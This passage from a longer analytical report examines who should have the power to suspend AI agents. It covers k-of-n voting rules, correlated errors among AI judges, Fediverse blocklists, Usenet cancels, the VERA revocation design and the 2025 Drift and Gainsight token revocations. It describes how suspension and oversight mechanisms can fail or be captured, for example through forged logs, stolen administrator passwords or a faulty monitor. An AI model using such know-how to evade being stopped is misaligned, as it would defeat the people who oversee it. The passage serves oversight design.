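Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies that must accept or reject projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz argued that an organisation's structure affects both the errors its members make and how those errors combine. They compared a hierarchy, in which every level must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which any one unit can approve it. Requiring everyone to agree before suspending an agent resembles the hierarchy, while letting any one person suspend it resembles the polyarchy.

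Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees with any threshold k and worked out which k is best. Applied to suspensions, their condition says that a project should require more than k votes when

β > (d/f)ᵏ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where β is the expected loss from suspending harmless agents divided by the expected gain from suspending harmful ones, if the project suspended every agent that anyone reported. The right-hand side measures how much more often exactly k yes votes occur for a harmful agent than for a harmless one. In the example it is 0.14 for one vote, 6.2 for two and 274 for three.

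If one holder votes yes and the other four vote no, the agent is probably harmless, because that result is seven times as common for harmless agents as for harmful ones. Two yes votes are more common for harmful agents. So when the two sides of β are equal and there is no delay, the best rule is 2-of-5. The any-one rule is attractive mainly because the first holder can act before the other four have replied.

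Sah and Stiglitz also found that the best k rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of people added. With the same f, d and reply times, requiring 5 of 15 holders to agree instead of 3 of 5 lowers the probability of suspending a harmless agent from 0.0012 to 0.0006 and raises the probability of suspending a harmful one from 0.837 to 0.999. It also cuts the average wait for enough yes votes from 2.6 hours to 1.3.

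The drawback is that fifteen volunteers may have to read each report. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviewing took no effort, a committee could get close to perfect decisions just by adding members. A project can save effort by asking people one at a time. Under the any-one rule, an average of 1.4 holders would then have to review a harmful agent, but the wait for a yes vote would rise from 0.6 hours to 2.8. Getting five yes votes this way would take ten hours.

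### The costs of deciding and of being overruled

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions the group would face. They argue that the best rule is the one with the lowest total of two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose when others make decisions against their interests. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and these rise as more people must agree.

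Their example of an any-person rule is a town where each resident can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense. Residents order too many repairs because each gets most of the benefit and pays only a small share of the cost. Similarly, an administrator can suspend a bot they find annoying and leave most of the harm to other people who depend on it.

Buchanan and Tullock distinguish this rule from one that gives the decision to a single named person, which they expect to have lower costs for most people. For example, in the numbers above, a single holder suspends 5% of harmless agents, while five holders who can each act alone suspend 23%. However, the single holder misses 30% of harmful agents and takes two hours to reply. Buchanan and Tullock add in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that having one decider has the lowest costs only if external costs are left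 out.

*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) argues that the total can be lowest at either extreme, or at several thresholds at once, and not only somewhere in the middle. In the five-holder example, letting any one holder suspend the agent gives the lowest total whenever a wrongful suspension does less harm than about six hours of damage.

The theory also explains why people disagree about the rule. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away someone's property. They mention zoning boards, which may need near-consensus among the neighbours before changing how a plot may be used. An operator whose income depends on an agent would want similar protection against its suspension. A volunteer who cleans up after agents and runs none would prefer to let one person suspend an agent. Both might agree to a rule in between if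 neither knew which role they would have.

### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

In the five-holder example, the any-one rule suspends more than a fifth of the harmless agents, even though nobody acts in bad faith. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Any one of several people can take an action. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. The person with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

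In their model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people who can each act, and to 58% with five. Likewise, in the suspension example, twenty holders who can each act alone and are each wrong 5% of the time would suspend 64% of the harmless agents they reviewed.

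Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators who can each block a bot, yet they don't block most harmless bots. One reason is that very few administrators look at most bots. A public noticeboard that alerts every administrator to a report gets a faster response, but it also means more people look at the case, which raises the chance that one of them will block a harmless bot.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. The person with the least favourable estimate of an action decides whether it happens, so useful actions fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If all five holders must agree to suspend an agent (5-of-5), a harmful agent keeps running 83% of the time, even though each holder would vote to suspend it 70% of the time.

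Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, holding a majority vote, or leaving the decision to one person, even one picked arbitrarily. They also suggest that people can keep deciding independently but demand stronger evidence before acting. If the five holders became more cautious and f fell from 0.05 to 0.01, d would fall to about 0.44, assuming their errors follow a bell curve. The any-one rule would then suspend 5% of harmless agents instead of 23%, and still suspend 94% of harmful ones. The average wait for a yes vote would rise from 0.6 hours to 1.1. Telling administrators to act alone only in clear cases may therefore achieve much of what requiring a second vote would, if they follow the advice.

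One objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also concede that if a group already discourages acting alone, asking members to defer would make that bias worse. The curse is also less serious when someone can undo the action. Lifting a mistaken suspension limits the harm, though it can start a damaging fight between people who disagree.

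### When everyone sees the same misleading report

The low error rates for 3-of-5 depend on holders making mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same report. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair blown to a crime scene by the wind, which may mislead every juror. They prove that however many jurors vote, the probability of a correct majority verdict can only approach the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

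Suppose someone has forged the logs of 4% of harmless agents, and each holder supports suspending those agents 70% of the time, the same rate as for a harmful agent. For the other 96%, each holder wrongly supports suspension about 2.3% of the time, which keeps each holder's overall error rate at 5%. The 3-of-5 rule now suspends 3.4% of harmless agents, almost 30 times as many as when errors were independent. The any-one rule suspends 14.5%, down from 22.6%, because more of the mistakes fall on the same agents.

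A second vote is therefore worth more if it is based on different evidence. Five people who all rely on the same screenshot may provide little more protection than one person would. One holder could read the complaint while another checks the site's log.

A platform might want AI models to serve as holders, since they can reply in seconds at any hour. But their errors tend to coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of statements relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

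k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is here the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Five judges already provided almost two effective votes, so the last four added very little. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

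Kohli's panel included older models, such as GPT-4o, but newer work has found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to share more errors, as do models from the same developer, so replacing weak models with better ones may not make a panel more independent. None of these tests involved suspending an agent, but they suggest that a project shouldn't count three AI votes as three separate opinions.

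### When holders wait for one another

The model also assumes that d stays the same however many holders there are. In practice, a person who sees a harmful agent may leave it to a colleague, as riders did with the escalator's stop button. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, analyse this as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person must pay a cost K so that everybody gets a benefit U. If all the players are alike and follow the game's symmetric equilibrium, each acts with probability

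1 − (K/U)^(1/(n − 1))

If the burden of acting is half the benefit, each person acts with probability 0.5 in a group of two but only 0.16 in a group of five. The probability that at least one person acts falls from 0.75 to 0.58, so by this theory, giving more people the power to suspend an agent could leave it running for longer.

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested this with 252 students. In each round, one player could steal from two or five others, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. Individual victims acted less often in the larger groups. In a second version, acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35, and the groups came to rely on the victim with the lower cost without discussing it. At first these low-cost players acted less often in larger groups, but the difference disappeared over repeated rounds.

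According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually confirm the prediction that each person does less in a larger group, but not the prediction that the group as a whole is less likely to act. Giving more people the power to suspend an agent therefore needn't slow suspensions, especially if one of them is on call and has an easy way to act.

Hesitation does more damage when several votes are needed. If it reduces d from 0.7 to 0.3, the any-one rule still suspends 83% of harmful agents, while 3-of-5 suspends only 16%. A higher threshold may partly offset this by making each person feel needed. In an experiment in *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, participants contributed to a shared pot more often when success required four contributors than when it required two. However, they were giving up money in a game, so the result may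 not apply to suspending agents, and feeling needed can't make an administrator vote while asleep.

### When holders have motives of their own

Suppose one of the five holders has quarrelled with an operator and always votes to suspend the operator's agent. Under the any-one rule, that holder succeeds every time. Under 2-of-5, the holder succeeds 19% of the time, because at least one of the other four must also vote to suspend by mistake. Under 3-of-5, at least two of them must make that mistake, and the success rate falls to 1.4%. This is the strongest argument for requiring a second vote, and it applies wherever holders and operators have personal or commercial disputes.

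If the operator is one of the holders and always votes no, the any-one rule still suspends a harmful agent 99% of the time, but the rate falls to 65% under a 3-of-5 rule and to zero under unanimity. Barring people from voting on their own agents fixes both problems if colleagues know about the conflict of interest. Wikipedia has a similar rule that bars administrators from blocking their opponents in a content dispute.

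Requiring unanimity also lets each member hold out for a concession, as Buchanan and Tullock observe. They point out that when a decision needs only some of the group, the others can ignore a member who makes unreasonable demands and ask someone else. Under a unanimity rule, an administrator could, for example, refuse to suspend a harmful agent until colleagues approved an unrelated bot.

No threshold protects a project if one person controls enough votes. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that an honest panel and one that someone has captured look most alike when the verdict is unanimous. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. A project needn't go that far, but five approvals within seconds of one another, when most administrators are asleep, could mean that someone has stolen the administrators' passwords.

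### Talking before voting

Even honest holders may not vote as they believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that if jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely. Feddersen explains in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Kellogg Insight) that under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else has voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may then conclude that the others know something, and vote to convict too.

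The same logic applies to suspensions. In the five-holder example, four honest yes votes and one no are about 12,000 times as likely for a harmful agent as for a harmless one, so a doubtful holder who trusts the others has a strong reason to vote yes too. But if all five reason this way, their votes no longer reflect what any of them saw. Sah and Stiglitz found that honest voting is the best strategy, but they considered only holders who follow their own evidence or vote against it, not those who ignore it.

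Discussion may solve this problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial to such models. It finds general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. That result applies poorly to suspensions, because a court can hold the defendant or retry the case after a mistrial, but a harmful agent keeps working whenever the people with the power to suspend it fail to agree.

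Discussion also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each member of a committee of n needs r minutes to explain what they know, the committee needs n × r minutes when everyone listens together, and (n − 1) times as long when members talk in pairs. Five holders who each need ten minutes would take 50 minutes together or 200 minutes in pairs.

Talking does not always improve a group's judgement either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models that judged whether answers were correct. No group that debated first did better than its strongest member, and the best vote of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. People may gain more from debate than these models did, particularly when one person knows that a log is forged. Holders could get some of that benefit and stay independent if each recorded a vote and the evidence for it before reading anyone else's.

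## Who can suspend an agent that works across a federation?

A rule such as 3-of-5 works only if all five administrators control the same account. In a federation they don't, so an agent can keep working on some servers even if most refuse its messages.

### Each server decides for itself

A Mastodon account belongs to one home server, which sends copies of the account's posts to other servers. According to Mastodon's documentation, moderation is always local, so administrators on other servers can change only their own server's copy of the account.

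Suppose an agent with an account on server A bothers people on servers A, B and C. A's administrators can freeze the account. This stops the agent from using it but leaves its posts in place, and the administrators can undo it at any time. Freezing is the closest the network has to a central off switch, though it affects only that one account.

B's administrators can "limit" the account, which hides its posts from everyone on B except its followers. If the account tries to follow someone on B, that person has to approve the request. The administrators can also use a stronger command that Mastodon calls "suspend". This is only partly a suspension in the sense used here, because it cuts the account's connections to people on B, and lifting it does not restore those connections. By default, the account can still read B's posts, so the command wouldn't stop an agent from collecting personal information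 unless B's administrators also changed a setting. Neither command affects C.

If the operator runs the agent's home server, its administrator is unlikely to suspend the agent. An interviewee in Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* (2025) said trolls could buy a cheap domain name, set up a server and be sending abuse within 20 minutes. Administrators of other servers can block the whole server, including any accounts it creates later, but this also cuts off everyone else there. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), two moderators said they wanted to block mastodon.social, the network's largest server, because they thought it was poorly moderated. Doing so would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. An agent with an account on a large server therefore has some protection from a server-wide block.

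### How separate blocks add up

Blocks between servers are common. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) collected 7,445 publicly listed blocks from April 2021 to May 2022, about 18 a day. Many others are hidden. Of the 1,807 Mastodon servers that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Almost half of the 169 mentioned bots.

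Shared blocklists combine these separate decisions. Maintainers compare the blocks on several servers and list any server that enough of those servers have blocked. Other administrators can then import the list. Mastodon lets them remove entries before they apply it, while some other programs can subscribe to a list and apply its updates automatically.

Most of these lists use a k-of-n rule, though the thresholds vary widely. The Bad Space lists a server once two communities have flagged it, and administrators can choose a stricter cut-off. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, publishes a list called CARIAD based on servers that host about half of all Mastodon accounts. Since 2026 it has offered versions that require 51%, 66% or 80% agreement. Garden Fence requires six of seven sources to agree. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023) reports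 that Garden Fence has 136 entries and quotes a caveat in its documentation that the list leaves out other servers an administrator may want to block.

The sources used to compile a blocklist may not be independent. Tier-0, a blocklist maintained by a developer known as Seirdy, generally includes servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. Seirdy explains in *fediverse blocklists* that a bare majority would be too low a threshold because some of the 27 closely resemble Tier-0 or mainly import it.

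Such copying makes it harder to get off a list than to get on. Suppose 15 servers independently block a newcomer, which puts it on Tier-0, and four of the other sources then copy the entry. The newcomer now has 19 votes against it, so five of the original 15 servers must lift their blocks before it drops off the list, whereas one would have been enough without the copies.

### Wrongful listings

A high threshold can screen out one administrator's personal preferences. A developer called Oliphant published a group of blocklists that drew partly on a server with a single user, who had blocked other servers because discussions of sex and romance made them uncomfortable. According to The Nexus of Privacy, blocks like these reached a merged list called unified-max. The administrator of pettingzoo.co found his own server on it and objected that the list could harm queer communities. A six-of-seven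 rule would have kept out any server that only one person had blocked.

A server can be widely blocked without being dangerous. The CARIAD list includes Threads, Meta's social network, because many servers have blocked it. IFTAS warns administrators who want to connect with Threads to make an exception before they import the list. It also acknowledges that large servers are more willing to block small ones, which may bias the list. If the same were true of agents, a volunteer's agent could be listed for behaviour that administrators would tolerate from a large company's agent.

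A single block can also do a lot of damage if it comes from a server that people depend on. Teckids, a group that works with children and teenagers, set up its own server because most others don't accept users under 16. *Parts of community cut off from floss.social* describes how floss.social's block cut people on the Teckids server off from groups there that belong to KDE, a free software project. Teckids said it had exhausted every other option and asked the KDE groups to contact floss.social's administrators. Its members could not easily move, because floss.social was the only other server Teckids knew of that accepted people their age.

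Mistaken blocks can cost people their income too. The Nexus of Privacy quotes a 2018 account of a widely used Twitter blocklist. The list's author had added many transgender artists who had done nothing wrong, and some reportedly lost all their sales. An agent's operator who depends on customers across a federation could lose income in the same way.

These are individual cases, so they don't show how often lists are wrong. Moderators also disagree about how much a mistake matters. One person told Zhang and colleagues that a wrongful block was "not the end of the world", because people could complain and would at most lose contact for a while. Another called blocking a "serious responsibility" because it affects the whole community's connections.

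### Getting off a list

To leave CARIAD, a server's administrator writes to IFTAS from an address at the listed domain with evidence that the problem is resolved. IFTAS usually handles such requests within three business days. It also removes a server when too few of IFTAS's sources still block that server. The Bad Space interviews the administrator and then holds a vote. Oliphant told Gehl that a listed server should make amends to the servers that blocked it, one at a time, until too few still block it to meet the threshold.

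Correcting a blocklist may not undo the blocks that came from it. If an administrator subscribes to the list, their server can remove an entry automatically, but an administrator who downloaded the list as a file last year keeps the old block until they notice it. Even after the block is removed, Mastodon doesn't restore the connections it cut.

Subscriptions spread mistakes quickly too. If most servers applied the same list automatically, its maintainers would have close to central control over suspensions. Jaz-Michael King, who founded IFTAS, told Gehl that anyone who disliked its lists should simply not use them. Opting out is harder for a small team. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that their server used a program to apply IFTAS's lists automatically because they had no time to maintain a list themselves.

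### When anyone could delete a message

Usenet, a worldwide discussion system that predates the web, gave people a much more powerful tool than a local block. Its servers copied messages to one another, and a "cancel" message was an instruction to every server that received it to delete an earlier message. *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999) explains that forging a cancel was fairly simple. In practice, anyone with some technical skill could therefore delete anyone else's message on every server that obeyed cancels.

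Some people used this power to remove spam with cancelbots, programs that searched for unwanted messages and cancelled them. In 1993 Richard Depew wrote one called ARMM to cancel messages from services that let people post anonymously. According to the Jargon File's *ARMM*, on the night of March 30 the program treated its own automatic messages as anonymous posts. It responded to each with another message, adding more text to the headers every time, and flooded a discussion group for administrators with more than 200 messages. Skirvin blames a spelling error and says the flood lasted several hours before the program was turned off. In another accident, which he considers worse, a badly configured cancelbot deleted every message from netcom.com, a large internet provider.

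Other people abused cancels deliberately. One spammer deleted complaints about his own spam. In September 1996, unknown attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels, some aimed at a group about Israel. A volunteer named Chris Lewis reposted nearly all the deleted messages, which was possible only because someone had kept copies and was willing to do the work.

Even the operators of useful cancelbots could be hard to hold to account. At one point, a bot called Cosmo Roadkill removed most of Usenet's spam. It made mistakes, and its anonymous operator never answered complaints.

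Some administrators responded by ignoring all cancels. Others adopted NoCeM, a system in which anyone could publish a notice advising people not to read a message. Each server or reader decided whether to delete the message, hide it or ignore the advice. A shared blocklist works similarly, as long as administrators check what they import.

ARMM shows the risk of letting automatic monitors suspend agents. If every server in a federation acted on any stop signal from any member, a faulty monitor on one server could shut down agents on all of them. Checking signatures would prevent forged signals, but it would not have stopped ARMM, which was running its owner's code.

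### A boycott with a week's notice

Usenet administrators could also act collectively against providers that refused to control abuse, a sanction called the Usenet Death Penalty. In the milder version, individual servers stopped accepting messages from the provider. In the stronger version, volunteers cancelled all of the provider's messages across Usenet.

Skirvin describes the procedure for the stronger version. After weeks of unchecked abuse, administrators warned the provider and then publicly discussed whether to act. If they reached a consensus, the provider had one more week to fix the problem before the cancels began. The cancels continued until the abuse stopped.

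Each administrator could act on the consensus or ignore it, as Bell (1998) pointed out in *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*. When activists threatened the provider @Home in 2000, Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* reported that tens of thousands of servers would carry out the cancels. America Online and EarthLink would not, so their customers would still see @Home's messages.

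The boycott could work without reaching everyone. On August 1, 1997, a loose coalition began cancelling messages from UUNET, then the world's largest internet provider. Reuters' *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) quotes the coalition as promising to cancel all traffic from the listed sources "until further notice". Four days later, UUNET (1997) announced a tougher policy against spam. The timing alone doesn't prove the boycott caused the change, but Internet News credited such boycotts with changing the behaviour of UUNET and CompuServe. Skirvin thought the political pressure mattered more than the deleted messages, and that the threat alone was usually enough.

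The sanction suited a company with customers to lose and staff who could fix the problem. An anonymous operator with a cheap server has much less reason to give in. A week's notice was too long for an emergency, but administrators could each block on their own server while the discussion went on, as with bans on Wikipedia. The boycott also punished every UUNET customer for the conduct of a few, which is easier to justify after a public warning.

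### An agent with more than one authorisation

On Mastodon, an agent usually depends on one home server. Business agents may have permission from several organisations at once, and if one withdraws its permission, the others may still want the agent to work.

The *VERA* design treats each grant of permission as a separate link. An organisation revokes a link, and the agent remains active as long as another unbroken chain of links connects it to a trusted starting point. The agents that should stop are

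reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where G is the whole network of permissions, e is the revoked link, and reach means every agent that a chain of valid links connects to a starting point. The backslash means "except", so the formula picks out the agents that had a valid chain before the revocation and have none after it.

Suppose servers A and B both authorise an agent to remove spam from a discussion board they share, and only A authorises a sub-agent to check images there. If A withdraws both authorisations, the spam agent stays active because B still authorises it, but the image checker must stop. If the spam agent had authorised the image checker, both would stay active, because the image checker's authorisation would trace back to B through the spam agent.

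Two simpler methods give the wrong result under this rule. One stops the agent whose link was revoked and everything below it, which would leave B without its spam agent. The other searches for affected agents only within A's own systems, so it would miss the image checker if that runs on another company's servers.

Simultaneous withdrawals can also leave an agent running without valid permission. If A and B both withdraw from the spam agent and a program checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other server still supports the agent, so the agent keeps running. In VERA's tests on about 40,000 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, checking each link separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

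### How the researchers tested VERA

The main test used workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and turned the recorded hand-offs between agents into signed permissions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority.

The next test replayed the revocation of single links. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid authorisation, VERA left it active every time, while the method that stops everything below a revoked link stopped it every time. Across 1,960 revocations, this second method stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. The method that searches only one organisation's systems did so in 49.0%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation. VERA also rejected all 500 revocations signed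 by someone without the authority to make them.

VERA's perfect score was partly built in, because the researchers defined the right answer by VERA's own rule. The test shows that the software follows the rule, not that the rule is a good one. The 20 repetitions added little because the workflows behaved the same way each time. The evidence about how agents share authority therefore comes from 25 designed examples.

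The design doesn't deliver revocations to the services that must act on them, and it relies on organisations not to sign contradictory records. An organisation that did could tell A that its permission had ended while showing B a record in which it was still valid.

### Should one member's withdrawal stop the agent for everyone?

VERA assumes that any one valid authorisation is enough, and says that a federation requiring approval from every member, or from k of its n members, would need a different formula. Choosing between these rules is a political decision for the members.

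The best argument for **stopping the agent only for the member that withdraws** is that each member answers to its own users. A may have withdrawn because the agent costs too much or because A has quarrelled with the agent's operator. Neither is a reason for B's users to lose their spam filter, and B's users cannot hold A's administrators to account. Letting any member stop the agent for everyone would also bring the any-one rule's high rate of wrongful suspensions.

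However, a local withdrawal doesn't protect A from what the agent does elsewhere. In the example, A can refuse the agent's messages on its own server, but the agent can still delete posts by A's users from the shared board, because B's permission covers the board.

The case for **stopping the agent for everyone** is strongest when the work needs every member's consent. Suppose two hospitals pool their patient records so that an agent can search them for drug side effects. If one hospital withdraws, the other's permission can't justify searching the first hospital's records. There is also some reason to stop the agent for everyone when A has found evidence that an attacker controls it. B's permission is still valid, but B gave it before anyone knew about the attack. The drawback is that any member can then end a service that the others depend on.

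A third rule would **pause the agent for everyone until the other members decide** whether to restart it. Its best defence is that A may know something the others don't, and a pause gives them time to find out. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be harmful. Let q be the probability that it is harming the other members, given that A has withdrawn. Let R be the harm it does them per hour if so, and W the value of its work to them per hour if not. A pause of any length has the lower expected cost when

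q > W / (W + R)

If a harmful agent does nine times as much damage per hour as a good one does good, pausing is better whenever more than one withdrawal in ten reflects a real danger. Withdrawals over cost would reflect one far less often than that, whereas reports of a stolen password would probably do so more often. A federation could therefore ask members to state whether they are just leaving or raising an alarm, and pause the agent only for an alarm, although a member with a grudge could raise a false one.

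The members would also have to settle what happens if a member doesn't reply. If the agent restarts automatically after a day, it may resume on a server whose only administrator is on holiday. If it stays off until each member acts, A's decision could keep it off that server indefinitely.

A also can't impose a pause on B's server. B has to agree beforehand to obey such alarms, much as administrators choose to subscribe to a blocklist, and it can withdraw its agreement later. Where members share a board or a database, whoever runs it can enforce the pause there for all of them.

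## Who should suspend an agent on a platform with many customers?

Unlike a federation of independent servers, a commercial platform has a single owner. The owner can suspend one tenant's copy of an agent or every copy at once, including those that are working properly. Others can also suspend the agent, and they may disagree with the owner about what to do.

### Four parties and three scopes

Suppose a software company sells a chat agent to other businesses. Each business puts a copy on its website and connects the copy to customer records stored on a larger company's platform. Four parties can each stop part of what the agent does.

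| Party | What it can suspend | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| One of the tenant's users | The agent's access to that person's own account | The tenant's copy |
| Tenant | Its own copy | Other tenants' copies |
| Vendor | Every copy, on every platform | Stolen tokens, unless it can cancel them with the platform |
| Platform owner | Every copy's access to its platform | The agent's access to other platforms |

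The tenant has the best claim to decide whether to suspend its own copy of the agent. It chose the agent, pays for it and loses the agent's work when the agent stops. It also has to answer to its customers if the agent harms them. Those customers may have the most at stake and the least control. A customer who has typed a phone number into the chat can close the window, but can't disconnect the agent from the tenant's records.

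The vendor knows how the agent works, so it can best tell a fault in the software from one tenant's bad instructions. The platform owner sees every tenant's traffic and may notice a pattern that no single tenant could see. The owner also has to protect customers who never installed the agent. But both the vendor and the owner can stop a tenant's copy of the agent without asking the tenant, and in 2025 two data thefts led them to do so on a large scale.

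### Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to Salesforce, a platform where businesses keep customer records. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from these connections to copy the records. The tokens gave them the chatbot's access directly, so they didn't need to manipulate the chatbot.

The thefts from Salesforce began by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that on August 9 the thieves also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection.

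Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) says that Salesloft worked with Salesforce to cancel the tokens, and that Drift was removed from AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace for apps. Google separately revoked the stolen email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, which neither Salesloft nor Salesforce controlled.

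Tenants knew much less. On August 20, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel their old tokens, but it did not tell them that anyone had stolen those tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned the public six days later. A tenant that took Salesloft's request for routine maintenance had no obvious reason to search its logs or change its other passwords.

On August 28, at 04:09 UTC, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection for all customers. Later that day it disabled every other Salesloft product, although its notices mentioned unusual activity only in Drift. By then Google had found that the thieves had also taken tokens for other services connected to Drift, and Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised treating all such tokens as compromised. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft products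 on September 7, after the security company Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs, but Drift stayed off "until further notice".

The first round of revocations came about two days after the last theft from Salesforce that Google had reported, and the second came ten days after it, so neither can have stopped the known thefts. The second round protected tenants against anything investigators might have missed, but it left them without products that may have been safe for ten days. Detection took most of the time between the first theft and the first revocations. At least eleven days passed before Salesloft's confirmation, and about one more before the revocations.

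### Gainsight, November 2025

Three months later, Salesforce revoked the tokens of another vendor, Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their existing customers. This time the vendor seems to have learned of the revocation from failed connections. Gainsight's running log of the incident, *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), first mentions the failures at 03:53 UTC on November 20 and, forty minutes later, attributes them to a revocation by Salesforce.

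HubSpot, which also stores customer records, followed that day by removing Gainsight's app from its marketplace, although nobody had seen suspicious activity there. Gainsight then lost its connection to Zendesk, a customer support service. According to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*, Gainsight said that its Staircase product was unaffected and that Salesforce had disconnected it out of caution.

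The known damage was much smaller than in August. Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* says the company knew of only a handful of customers with affected data. The number may be small because Salesforce acted early, the thieves had less access, or some victims had not yet found out. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, told firms to check their logs back to October 23, four weeks before the revocation.

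Salesforce had disabled Salesloft's non-Drift products for ten days, but Gainsight's customers waited longer. Salesforce approved Gainsight's main connection again on December 10, after 20 days. The HubSpot connection came back on December 18, after 28 days, and the last of the Salesforce packages on January 7, after 48. Salesforce could stop the main connection on its own, but restarting it required Gainsight to pass Salesforce's review and each tenant to authorise the app again.

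Gainsight could not determine how the tokens leaked, but it blamed their long life, since a token issued in 2017 might still have worked in 2025. Tokens that expired after a day would have protected tenants from old leaks without anyone having to suspend anything.

Salesforce used the same power in June 2026 against Klue Battlecards, an app for tracking competitors, after noticing unusual activity. In ten months it had cut off three vendors' products for every customer.

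### The case for one switch

If the platform leaves the decision to tenants, they will act at different speeds. Suppose 700 tenants receive a warning and take an average of one day to revoke the agent's access, with the same kind of random reply times as in the five-administrator example. Half will act within 17 hours, but the slowest will take about a week. The platform can revoke the agent's access for all of them in minutes.

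A tenant that responds slowly can also expose others. The Drift thieves searched the records for passwords and cloud service keys, including in customer support cases, where people sometimes paste them when asking for help. If company B once sent its password to company A's support team, A's delay puts B at risk, and B cannot revoke A's tokens.

Many tenants would struggle to tell whether their own copy was safe. FINRA's recommended checks included looking for bulk exports, connections from certain commercial proxy services and requests from a program that called itself "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A large bank has staff who can do that, but a shop with five employees probably doesn't. The platform can run one search across all its tenants.

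Whether all this justifies stopping every copy depends on how many are compromised and how long the interruption lasts. Let q be the share of tenants whose copies are compromised. Each of these loses R an hour until someone revokes its tokens, which takes D hours on average if tenants act alone. Being without the agent costs any tenant W an hour, and the platform needs T hours to restore it. If the platform would act at once, and tenants with safe copies would otherwise keep using them, a platform-wide suspension does less harm when

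q × D × (R − W) > (1 − q) × T × W

Suppose the theft does a compromised tenant 100 times as much harm per hour as losing the agent would, and tenants take a day to act. If the platform needs 20 days to restore the agent, as with Gainsight's main connection, stopping every copy is better than waiting for tenants only when more than about one tenant in six is compromised. If the platform can restore safe copies within a day, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

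The formula leaves out the harm that one tenant's delay does to others, and including that harm would lower both thresholds. It also assumes that somebody can tell which copies are safe. Early in an incident nobody may know q, and the platform may reasonably stop every copy while it finds out. The case for keeping them all stopped gets weaker each day, so a platform that wants this power should also be ready to restore the safe copies quickly.

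### What the other tenants lose

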